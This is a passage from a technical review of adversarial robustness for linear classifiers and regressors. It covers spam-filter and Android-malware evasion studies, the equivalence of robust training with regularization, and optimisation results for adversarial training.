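Logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but its weights were more extreme. Adding the word with the most negative weight moved the median blocked message 63% of the way to the filter's threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Spammers who have to guess tend to miss such words, which may be why logistic regression was slightly harder to evade without queries. With queries, it was much easier to evade. Stronger regularization raised the number of words needed to evade logistic regression by 60% to 100%, but naive Bayes was still harder to evade.

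Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Under the best-word attack, naive Bayes let through 87% of the spam it had been blocking, and logistic regression let through over 99.9%. After retraining on mail that included attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the simulated spammer kept using the same list of 1,000 words, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when spammers search for words again. Retraining on incoming mail also gives spammers a chance to poison the filter.

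### Training for lost or overwritten features

An adversary may also remove features. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained an SVM to withstand the worst deletion of K features from each example. Setting feature j to zero lowers the margin by y·wⱼxⱼ, so the worst deletion removes the K largest of these terms. Training minimises the hinge loss on the remaining features, plus the ridge penalty. The problem remains convex, but it has roughly one variable for every feature of every training example, so it takes far more computation than an ordinary SVM. Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, used linear programming to solve an approximation to a similar problem.

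Globerson and Roweis tested their method on 12 pairs of MNIST digits that are hard to separate with an SVM, using 50 training images per digit. As they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels, the method's error rose more slowly than that of an ordinary SVM. On a public spam collection, the method did better even with nothing deleted, possibly because the ordinary SVM overfitted its 50 training messages. On one author's mail, the advantage disappeared beyond 20 deletions.

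However, they deleted the test features at random and chose K using data with the same kind of deletions. For 4s and 7s with 50 pixels missing, the best K was 25, since random deletions do less harm than deletions chosen by an attacker. The experiments are good evidence of robustness to dead pixels and missing words, but they don't measure robustness to an attacker.

If the attacker can set k features to any value, they can flip every prediction of a linear model that has even one nonzero weight. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) therefore replaces the linear model's sum with a truncated sum. The classifier computes the products wᵢxᵢ, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest, which removes any extremely large value. *Binary Classification Under ℓ₀ Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions about the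 data, the error under attack approaches the lowest error possible with no attacker as d grows, provided k is at most about √d. The weights still matter, and *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) notes that optimising them can set the weights of non-robust features to zero.

### Even weights against Android malware

Drebin, an Android malware detector, uses a linear SVM with yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or contains a certain web address. Changing k such features lowers the score by at most k times the largest absolute weight. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces Sec-SVM, a version trained with upper and lower limits on every weight. These limits spread the weight over many features.

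Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps, kept 10,000 features and allowed false alarms on 1% of benign apps. An attacker who knew the weights could cut the plain SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features, but needed to change 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. They call this an improvement of about ten times, although 15 is 7.5 times 2. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 in the plain SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM's detection was only slightly worse than the plain SVM's.

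This protection also fails once the attacker makes enough changes, because the malware then has nearly the same features as benign apps and no choice of weights can separate the two. Demontis and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that so many changes would be hard to make without breaking the app.

### From feature vectors to real messages and apps

Editing lists of features can't settle that argument. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which edit the list, from problem-space attacks, which edit the app itself. Feature-space attacks can overstate the danger, because there may be no working app with the edited features. They can also understate the danger, because one edit to an app may change many features at once.

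Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) altered real malware from a dataset of about 170,000 apps in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Every app they managed to rebuild evaded its detector, both for the plain SVM and for Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM forced them to change more features, but most apps still took less than 100 seconds to alter. They concluded that counting changed features had made the defence look stronger than it was. Sec-SVM also detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%) before any attack, compared with 5,330 (90%) for the plain SVM. This loss is much larger than the one Demontis and colleagues reported, though the two detectors may have had different false-alarm rates.

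However, the perfect success rate leaves out apps that the tool failed to build, and the others were tested mainly by checking that they installed and started. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that earlier attacks of this kind often broke the app, and that such weak tests had inflated their success rates. Their own attack, which they tested by comparing each app's behaviour before and after modification, still evaded four detectors at high rates and roughly halved detections by commercial scanners. Demontis and colleagues were thus right that altering an app without breaking it is difficult, but attackers can still evade detection.

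In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android malware detectors, including the plain SVM and Sec-SVM, while seeing only each detector's verdict. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. It relies on a type of modification that Scano and colleagues found unreliable, so the share of malware that evades detection and still works may be lower. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to below 17%, even for attackers with full access to the detector, but it protected less well when attackers could make kinds of modifications that the defender had not trained against.

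A 2025 competition tested detectors against feature-space attacks, problem-space attacks and changes in apps over time. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an entry that beat its nearest competitor by a relative margin of up to 266% on feature-space attacks and up to 217% on problem-space attacks. Robustness measured on feature vectors can therefore carry over to real apps, although Sec-SVM shows that it doesn't always.

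The evidence on spam is less realistic. Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, counted the words added to a message but did not test whether anyone would still read it or buy the product. Fawcett complained that researchers generally treated spam filtering as a static text classification problem, and noted that realistic data are hard to obtain and share.

The Android results also don't show whether evenly distributed weights would help with tabular data such as card transactions. Lowd and Meek give the example of a fraudster who forgoes certain purchases to avoid detection and so earns less. Whether such weights would help there depends on how many purchases the fraudster can forgo and still profit.

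## When robust training is the same as regularization

The robust losses derived earlier grow with ‖w‖∗, and regularization also penalises the size of the weights. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, says that norm-regularized SVMs have "a hidden robustness property", because they also solve a robust problem that has no penalty. Whether a penalty and an attacker lead to the same weights depends mainly on how the attacker's budget is divided among the training examples. If all examples share one budget, there are exact equivalences for both SVMs and linear regression. Adversarial training gives each example its own budget, so the match is usually only approximate.

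### SVMs and a shared budget

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, considered an attacker who can change every training input, as long as the norms of all the changes add up to at most c. They proved that if no linear classifier can separate the two classes in the training set, then for every w and b

worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss + c‖w‖∗.

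Robust training minimises the left side, and training an SVM with a norm penalty minimises the right side, so both give the same classifier.

The proof starts from the fact that the hinge loss rises by at most 1 when the margin falls by 1. A change δᵢ therefore adds at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖∗ to the loss, and all the changes together add at most c‖w‖∗. The attacker can reach this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls. When the classes aren't separable, every choice of w and b misclassifies at least one example.

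Giving each example a separate budget creates a different problem. Suppose three training examples have margins of 2, 0.5 and −1, so their hinge losses total 2.5, and let ‖w‖∗ = 1. An attacker with a shared budget of 1 can raise the total to 3.5. An attacker who can change each input by 1 can raise the three losses to 0, 1.5 and 3, for a total of 4.5. These changes have a total size of 3 but add only 2 to the loss, because lowering the first margin from 2 to 1 causes no hinge loss. With other weights, a different number of examples might have margins above 1, so the increase isn't a fixed multiple of ‖w‖∗.

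Earlier work on robust classifiers gave each example a separate budget, which Xu and colleagues consider too conservative. To cover every attack of total size c, each example needs a budget of c, so with 1,000 examples the attacker can make changes totaling 1,000c. They cite evidence that a norm-regularized classifier often does better than one trained with separate budgets when the disturbance is non-adversarial noise. Separate budgets are the more natural model for a test-time attacker, though, because a spammer who disguises one message can disguise the next just as thoroughly.

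A penalty of λ‖w‖∗ on the average hinge loss corresponds to a perturbation budget of nλ shared across the n training examples. This budget is large enough to change every example by λ, so an SVM with this penalty minimises an upper bound on the adversarial training loss at radius λ.

If the classes are separable, the penalty may overstate the effect of the shared budget. For example, when every margin is at least 2 and ‖w‖∗ = 1, a total budget of 0.5 causes no hinge loss, but the penalty still adds 0.5. This exception matters for models with more features than training examples, because a linear classifier can usually separate their training data.

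SVMs also normally penalise the squared norm, λ‖w‖₂², rather than the norm itself. Xu and colleagues note that the two penalties produce the same set of classifiers as their strengths vary, because the hinge loss and the norm are both convex. But which strengths match depends on the data. If the hinge losses are summed and ŵ is the fitted weight vector, equating the slopes of the two penalties at ŵ gives c = 2λ‖ŵ‖₂, so someone who chooses λ can calculate the budget c only after training.

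Xu and colleagues use their theorem to explain why regularized SVMs predict well on ordinary new data. They pair test examples with nearby training examples of the same class and treat the difference within each pair as a perturbation. As the training set grows, the share of test examples without a close partner falls to zero, and the theorem bounds the loss on the rest. The argument concerns random differences between samples, so it doesn't imply protection against an attacker who makes larger changes.

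### Least squares and the square-root lasso

The link between robustness and regularization is older for regression. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, minimised the worst-case error of least squares when the data are known only to within some bound. Collect the training inputs in a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let the matrix Δ contain the attacker's changes. The Frobenius norm of Δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the attacker changes only the inputs and this norm is at most c, then

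max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + c‖w‖₂.

The vector y − Xw contains the residuals, the differences between the true and predicted values. The attacker alters this vector by Δw, whose length is at most c‖w‖₂. The worst Δ makes this change point in the same direction as the residuals, so an example with twice the residual receives twice the change. El Ghaoui and Lebret interpret their method as Tikhonov regularization, another name for ridge regression, and note that it gives a rigorous way to calculate the penalty's strength. The formula contains the length of the residual vector, not its square, so here too the λ of ordinary ridge regression that corresponds to c depends on the data.

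The lasso corresponds to a separate budget for each feature. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let the attacker change each column of X by a vector of Euclidean length at most c. The column for feature j can then add at most c|wⱼ| to the length of the residual vector, and the attacker can align all the columns' effects. The worst-case length is

‖y − Xw‖₂ + c(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

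Minimising this objective gives the square-root lasso, which has the same solutions as the ordinary lasso after adjusting the penalty strength. Column-wise limits suit data in which each feature is measured with noise of roughly known size. They also explain why the lasso selects features, because a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed perturbation.

With least squares, robust training is no longer equivalent to regularization when each example has a separate attack budget. Suppose there are two training examples, ‖w‖₂ = 1 and the attacker can move each input by a Euclidean distance of 1. If the residuals are 3 and 4, the attack raises them to 4 and 5, and the length of the residual vector rises from 5 to 6.40. If the residuals are 0 and 5, the attack raises them to 1 and 6, and the length rises from 5 to 6.08. The weights have the same norm in both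 cases, so no penalty on the weights alone can account for both increases. With a shared Frobenius budget of √2, which is large enough for either attack, the length rises to 6.41 in both cases.

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when robust training is equivalent to regularization. With a separate budget for each example, robust regression equals a norm penalty if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest absolute error, because the attack adds ε‖w‖∗ to every absolute error, whatever its size. The equivalence fails if the loss is the length of the residual vector. For least squares and a max-norm attacker, they could only show that the smallest achievable worst-case residual length lies between the minimum values of two penalized problems, which add ε‖w‖₁ and √n·ε‖w‖₁ to the residual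 length. With 442 examples, the stronger penalty is 21 times the weaker one. They also proved that when the equivalence fails, robust training and the corresponding penalized problem may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty strength λ.

### Logistic regression and shifts in the data distribution

An attacker can also shift the distribution that the data come from. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, where the cost depends on how far the probability moves. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, trained logistic regression to minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training sample. Moving an input costs the norm of the change, and flipping a label costs κ. If κ is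 infinite, so that labels can't change,

worst expected loss = average logistic loss + ρ‖w‖∗.

This holds for separable data as well, because the attacker can move a small part of the probability very far. Suppose every margin is 2, ‖w‖∗ = 1 and ρ = 1. Moving all inputs by 1 raises the logistic loss from 0.13 to 0.31, as in adversarial training. Moving 1% of the probability by 100 instead gives that part a margin of −98 and raises the average loss to 1.11. Moving smaller and smaller parts farther brings the average loss arbitrarily close to 1.13, the value the formula gives. The exact equivalence relies on extreme inputs, which may be impossible in practice. If the inputs must stay within a bounded set, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the worst case is generally much harder to compute.

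Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider an infinite κ untenable in most applications, since it assumes that the features fully determine the label and that every recorded label is correct. With a finite κ, the attacker can flip labels, which raises the logistic loss of a correctly classified example by exactly its margin. The robust loss then adds a penalty on margins above a threshold that grows with κ, which discourages very confident predictions. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) also calls the finite case more relevant in practice and develops a faster algorithm for it.

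If ρ is large enough, the true distribution probably lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of the sample, and the worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the true expected loss. With many features, the radius needed for this guarantee shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. In the bound that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use, it eventually falls like n^(−1/d), so with 10 features, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, derived a better guarantee by limiting the size of the weights, and extended the equivalence to many other losses for regression and classification. For a broader class of models, Gao and Chen (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, showed that Wasserstein robustness approaches a penalty on the gradient of the loss.

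The table lists the equivalences for linear models.

| Limit on the attacker | Training loss | Equivalent penalty | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norms of all changes add up to at most c | Total hinge loss | c‖w‖∗ | Classes not separable |
| Frobenius norm of all changes at most c | Length of residual vector | c‖w‖₂ | None |
| Change to each feature's column at most c | Length of residual vector | c‖w‖₁ | None |
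| Change to each example at most ε | Total absolute error | nε‖w‖∗ | None |
| Change to each example at most ε | Largest absolute error | ε‖w‖∗ | None |
| Change to each example at most ε | Squared or hinge loss | None in general | – |
| Wasserstein distance at most ρ | Average logistic loss | ρ‖w‖∗ | Labels can't change |

### Adversarial training with a single example

Adversarial training for linear regression combines the squared loss with a separate budget for each example, so it has no exact penalty in general. The difference is already visible with one feature and one training example, (x, y), and no offset. Adversarial training minimises

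(|y − wx| + ε|w|)².

As w moves from 0 towards y/x, the error falls by |x| for each unit of weight, while the attack's effect rises by ε. If ε is below |x|, every step reduces the loss, so the solution is w = y/x, a perfect fit. If ε is above |x|, every step increases the loss, so the solution is w = 0. At ε = |x|, all weights from 0 to y/x are equally good. Ridge regression instead minimises (y − wx)² + λw², which gives w = xy/(x² + λ). The table compares the robust and ridge solutions for x = 2 and y = 6.

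| Value of ε or λ | Adversarial training with radius ε | Ridge regression with penalty λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.67 |
| 1.9 | 3 | 2.03 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.86 |

The units of ε and λ differ, so only the pattern within each column is meaningful. Ridge regression shrinks the weight as soon as λ is positive, because near a perfect fit a small error adds almost nothing to the squared loss. In adversarial training, even a small error adds noticeably to the loss, because the attacker makes it larger before it is squared.

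### The interpolation and zero thresholds

Ribeiro and colleagues proved that both extremes also occur with many examples. The perfect fit requires an overparameterized model, which has more features than training examples, and the examples' inputs must be linearly independent. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly. Since all their residuals are zero, their adversarial loss is simply ε²‖w‖∗², and the best of them is the minimum-norm interpolator, the one with the smallest ‖w‖∗. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that this interpolator minimises the adversarial loss over all weights if and only if

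0 < ε ≤ 1/(n·max |αᵢ|).

The numbers αᵢ come from a convex optimisation problem. Each can be read as the rate at which the smallest possible ‖w‖∗ grows when the target yᵢ changes, so |αᵢ| is large for examples that are hard to fit. Leaving a small error t on example i adds about 2ε‖w‖∗t/n to the average loss, but it also permits smaller weights, which reduce the loss by about 2ε²‖w‖∗|αᵢ|t. The reduction is larger than the increase once ε exceeds 1/(n|αᵢ|), so the example with the largest |αᵢ| determines the threshold.

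Ridge regression reaches the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm only in the limit as λ goes to zero, but adversarial training reaches it at a positive radius and gives the same solution at every smaller positive radius. Ribeiro and colleagues confirmed this with synthetic data that had 60 training examples and 200 features. With adversarial training, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the calculated threshold, whereas with ridge regression and the lasso it declined gradually.

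At the other extreme, the solution is w = 0 if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / (|y₁| + … + |yₙ|),

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attacker. For a max-norm attacker, the numerator is the largest absolute value of Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ over all features j. Beyond this radius, no feature predicts the target well enough to justify the vulnerability that its weight creates. With a single example, both thresholds equal |x|, which is why the solution jumps straight from a perfect fit to zero.

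### Between the thresholds

For other radii, expanding the square shows how close adversarial training comes to ordinary regularization. If rᵢ are the residuals, the loss is

average of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖∗·(average of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖∗².

The last term is a penalty on the weights alone, but the middle term also depends on the residuals. If the average absolute residual didn't change with w, the expression would be a squared loss plus a penalty on ‖w‖∗. Minimizing it would give the same solution as the lasso for a max-norm attacker, or as ridge regression for a Euclidean attacker, at some value of λ.

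Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which this is exactly true. All targets must be positive, every feature must have mean zero in the training set, and ‖w‖∗ must be at most the smallest value of yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖. The last condition keeps every prediction from exceeding its target, so no residual is negative, and the average absolute residual is the average target minus the average prediction. The average prediction is zero because the features have mean zero, so the average absolute residual equals the average target, which doesn't depend on w.

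They also argue that the match holds approximately in large samples if the features have mean zero and a symmetric distribution. They treat the sign of each residual as unrelated to the features, which is reasonable when the residuals are noise. But shrinking the weights creates errors that do depend on the features, so the argument becomes less convincing as the radius grows.

A firmer argument applies when the features are Gaussian and the data unlimited. The closed-form adversarial risk given earlier for a Euclidean attacker increases with both the standard risk and ‖w‖₂, so the weights that minimize it must have the lowest standard risk of all weights with the same norm. Ridge regression finds the same weights at a suitable λ, unless the attack radius is so large that the solution is zero. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) calls the connection between adversarial training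 and ridge regression well established, but the two are exactly equivalent only under conditions such as these.

### Results on the Diabetes data

In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared the methods on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The 10 variables are age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the target is disease progression a year later. For each method, they plotted the regularization path, which shows how the coefficients change with the penalty or the radius. They used 200 values for adversarial training and ridge regression.

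The paths for max-norm adversarial training and the lasso looked very similar, and both set some coefficients to exactly zero. In the later paper, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted the coefficients against the sum of their absolute values, which removes the difference in scale between ε and λ. The two paths were then almost indistinguishable, and they stayed similar beyond the part where the paper's conditions for an exact match held.

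Euclidean adversarial training resembled ridge regression over part of the path. But all its coefficients collapsed to zero at a radius of about 0.3, as the zero threshold predicts, while those of ridge regression declined slowly. The dataset had far more patients than variables, so there was no interpolation threshold to observe. The comparison is visual and covers only this small dataset, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how close the match usually is.

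### Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

Adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso. Suppose the targets are y = Xw₀ + e, where w₀ contains the true weights and e is noise. A standard guarantee on the lasso's prediction error requires λ to be greater than 3‖Xᵀe‖/n, where the norm is the max norm. If the noise doubles, so does the required penalty, and in practice the noise level is often unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar guarantee for max-norm adversarial training, which requires

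ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖ / (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|).

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. This happens because the middle term of the expanded loss multiplies ‖w‖₁ by the average absolute residual. Noisier data have larger residuals, so the penalty grows automatically. The square-root lasso has the same advantage.

If the noise is Gaussian and the features have absolute value at most M, a suitable radius is proportional to M√(log d/n). Ribeiro and colleagues used a version of this rule to predict a trait from genetic markers in a wheat dataset. They replaced the unknown noise in the formula with random numbers and got results comparable to a lasso tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to compare penalties.

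This radius is chosen for accurate prediction on clean data and does not depend on what an attacker can do. For M = 1 and 1,000 features, the radius without the constant is 0.26 with 100 training examples and 0.026 with 10,000. An attacker's radius doesn't shrink when the defender collects more data, so a model trained this way may offer little protection.

### Are regularized models robust?

The equivalences show that a regularized model is the best linear model for some worst case, but that may not be the worst case a particular attacker can cause. For example, the norm may be wrong. Ridge regression keeps ‖w‖₂ small, but a max-norm attacker's effect depends on ‖w‖₁, which can be √d times as large. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights of equal absolute size with ‖w‖₂ = 1, and an input has a margin of 2. A Euclidean attack of radius 0.5 lowers the margin only to 1.5. A max-norm attack of radius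 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2, which flips the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem for minimum-norm interpolators. When the training norm matches the attack, adding features can make the interpolator more robust, as it did in their experiments. When a max-norm attack is used against the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm, their upper bound on the damage contains an extra factor of √d, which is consistent with earlier examples in which adding features made such models easier to attack.

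The budget may also be too small. An SVM trained on 10,000 examples with a shared budget of 100 allows for an average change of only 0.01 per example. In overparameterized regression, adversarial training gives the same weights at any radius from just above zero to the interpolation threshold, so raising the radius within this range adds no robustness. These weights also fit all the noise in the training targets. A very large budget can shrink the weights to zero, which makes the model immune to every test-time attack but also makes it ignore its inputs. Checking a fitted classifier's margins on test data, as described earlier, is a better way to judge its robustness than relying on a penalty in training.

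Robustness to small changes in the inputs does not imply robustness to other changes in the training set. A method is stable if deleting one training example never changes the fitted model much. Xu and colleagues prove, in the same paper that derives the lasso from column-wise perturbations, that a method that favours sparse weights can't be stable. The lasso can therefore be the optimal defence against bounded noise in every feature and still change substantially when one example is removed.

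## Why the linear case is tractable, and where that ends

Adversarial training is much easier for a linear model than for a neural network, even though it is generally not exactly equivalent to adding a penalty. The worst perturbation has a formula, the training loss is convex in the weights, and for Gaussian data a few numbers determine the risk. Kernel SVMs still have a convex training loss, but no formula for the worst perturbation. Even a linear model, which has both, can be slow or unstable to train with standard methods.

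### The attacker's problem and the learner's problem

Maximising a convex loss over a set of perturbations is hard in general, because the loss can have a separate peak at every corner of the set. For a max-norm attack on a 784-pixel image, the set has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A linear model removes the need to search them, because the perturbation δ affects the loss only through the single number w·δ.

In a deep network, the perturbation passes through several nonlinear layers, and no single number captures its effect. Training therefore relies on a local search such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the input back into the perturbation set whenever it leaves. The search can stop at a local maximum, so the loss it finds may be lower than the true worst case. A network can do well against the perturbations used in training and still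 fail against ones that raise the loss more.

The learner's problem is convex for a separate reason. For any fixed choice of perturbations, the training loss is convex in w and b. The adversarial loss at each w and b is the largest of these losses, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. This argument requires only a convex loss and a score that is linear in the parameters, not the formula for the worst perturbation. A deep network's score is not linear in its parameters because the network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next.

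| Model | Finding the worst perturbation | Adversarial loss as a function of the parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | Exact formula | Convex |
| Kernel SVM | Local search or bounds | Convex |
| Deep network | Local search or bounds | Not convex |

Gaussian data simplify the linear case further. For linear regression with independent features and a Euclidean attacker, the closed-form risk given earlier depends only on the standard risk s² and on ‖w‖₂, however many entries w has. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) extends this idea to two classes with different Gaussian distributions and to training itself. As the number of features grows, the learning curve approaches a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations. Exact formulas for finite training sets use a Gaussian comparison method instead.

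### Why a constant step size can fail

At each step, gradient descent subtracts the step size times the slope of the loss from the weights. The earlier example with one training point, x = 2 and y = 6, shows how an attacker complicates this. Without an attacker, ordinary least squares minimises (6 − 2w)². Starting from w = 2 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives 2.8, 2.96 and 2.992, and is soon very close to 3.

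With ε = 0.5, the adversarial loss is (|6 − 2w| + 0.5|w|)², which also has its minimum at w = 3. The same step size now gives 2.90, 3.40, 2.15, 2.98 and 3.44, and the weight keeps jumping back and forth. The ordinary loss is flat at w = 3, but the adversarial loss has a kink there, with a slope of −4.5 just to the left and 7.5 just to the right. The steps therefore don't shrink to zero as the weight approaches the minimum.

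Sabelli proved a more general result for least squares with a Euclidean attacker, many Gaussian features and stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example at each step. If the targets contain no noise, a range of constant step sizes brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum in ordinary least squares, but no constant step size guarantees this in adversarial training. At the robust optimum, the gradients for individual examples cancel only on average, so each new example still pushes the weights away from it. Sabelli also derived the best step size at every stage, which falls to zero at the optimum, but it can't be used directly because calculating it requires knowing the optimum.

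### An adaptive ridge penalty

The slope of the closed-form risk also explains what training does along the way. Up to a common factor, it equals the slope of s² + λ‖w‖₂², the ridge objective, with λ held at its current value of

λ = (ε² + √(2/π)·ε·s/‖w‖₂) / (1 + √(2/π)·ε·‖w‖₂/s).

The common factor is the denominator, which multiplies the step size. With ε = 0.1, s might be 1 and ‖w‖₂ 0.1 early in training, when the errors are large and the weights small, which gives λ ≈ 0.80. If s later falls to 0.1 and ‖w‖₂ grows to 1, λ is only 0.01 and the effective step size is 1.8 times the nominal one. Training thus starts with a strong ridge penalty that weakens as the fit improves.

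Under the Gaussian assumptions of the previous section, the robust optimum is a ridge solution. Sabelli showed that training resembles ridge regression with these adaptive settings throughout. Over a fixed stretch of training, the gap between the two learning curves is at most proportional to ε². If the ratio of ‖w‖₂ to s converges, training ends at the ridge solution for the final λ. Along a direction in which the data have variance v, the weight in that solution is v/(v + λ) times the true weight. With λ = 0.08, this is 93% of the true weight where the variance is 1 but only 11% where the variance is 0.01. Robust training therefore mainly shrinks the weights along directions in which the data hardly vary, which Tanay and Griffin blamed for boundary tilting.

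### Large steps on separable data

If some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed perturbation, the logistic regression loss has no minimum, because scaling up that classifier's weights w always lowers the loss. The predicted classes depend only on the direction of w, so the direction that w approaches during training determines the resulting classifier.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied this case for a max-norm attacker and a model without an offset. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size approaches the solution of

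maximise over ‖w‖₂ = 1: the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ over all examples i.

This is the direction a maximum-margin SVM would find if it were trained on every perturbed copy of every example. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues covered only step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features, which nobody uses in practice.

One of Feng and Paudice's datasets has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled +1, with ε = 0.25. Ordinary training approaches the direction (0.89, 0.45). The attacker can reduce the first input's second feature to zero, so adversarial training approaches (1, 0), which ignores that feature. This raises the smallest margin under attack from 0.224 to 0.25.

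Convergence to this direction is extremely slow. The distance to the limit shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and this two-input dataset shows that no faster rate holds in general. For this dataset, the formula gives a distance of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. A model trained for a realistic number of steps may therefore still be some way from the direction that training favours.

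The loss itself falls much faster on any given dataset, roughly like 1/t, but no such rate holds uniformly across datasets. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps may make the loss jump around at first, but it eventually falls steadily, and a well-chosen large step size speeds up training. Feng and Paudice proved that neither the eventual steady decrease nor the speedup carries over to adversarial training. For any sufficiently large number of steps T, they constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed level, whatever the step size. If training continues forever on this dataset, the loss goes up infinitely many times.

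The dataset consists of one example with one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones. The attacker can cancel the tiny features, so their best weights are zero, but every gradient step overshoots zero. The term ε‖w‖₁ adds up these small errors, and their sum outweighs the progress on the large feature. For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion features. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all datasets, but it doesn't suggest that adversarial logistic regression usually fails on ordinary ones.

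In deep networks, adversarial training also changes the curvature of the loss. During ordinary training, the largest curvature, called sharpness, tends to rise to about 2 divided by the step size and then stay near that value. Feng and Paudice trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and found that sharpness under adversarial training rose at first but then drifted downwards. Random perturbations didn't have this effect, which suggests that the decline comes from using worst-case perturbations. Their theoretical explanation covers only a toy model with two parameters.

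### Solvers for linear adversarial training

Ribeiro and colleagues noted in 2022 that adversarial linear regression was convex but still quite inefficient to solve. General-purpose convex solvers are accurate but become very slow when there are many features. Methods for deep networks converge slowly, although they scale well. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues therefore developed separate solvers for regression and classification in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024).

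The regression solver turns the problem into a series of weighted ridge regressions. It relies on the identity

(a + c)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + c²/(1 − η),

where a is the absolute residual of an example and c is the attack's effect, ε‖w‖∗. The best η is a/(a + c). With a = 3 and c = 1, for example, η is 0.75, and the two terms are 12 and 4, which add up to 16. The solver starts with equal weights on all examples and fits a ridge regression. It then calculates η for every example from the new residuals, updates the weights and the penalty, and repeats. An example's weight is 1/η, so examples with small residuals count more than in ordinary least squares. A small added constant prevents division by zero when an example fits perfectly.

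For classification, the difficulty is the kink in ‖w‖∗. The solver replaces the attack's effect with a variable t and minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−mᵢ + t)), where mᵢ is the clean margin, subject to t ≥ ε‖w‖∗. This loss is smooth, so ordinary gradient steps work well. After each step, the solver moves w and t to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For a max-norm attacker, this move shrinks all weights by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. The weights on useless features can then settle at zero, whereas in Feng and Paudice's example they jump across it.

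After k steps, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/√k for training with the fast gradient sign method, 1/k for the new solver and 1/k² for an accelerated version. Cutting the bound to a hundredth therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps with the first method, 100 times as many with the second and 10 times as many with the third.

Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from their whole genome sequences. Their solver finished in less than five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day. With a radius set by the rule described earlier, the model explained 35% of the variance in clean data, compared with 38% for a tuned lasso, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

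### Kernels lose the formula

A kernel model's score is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

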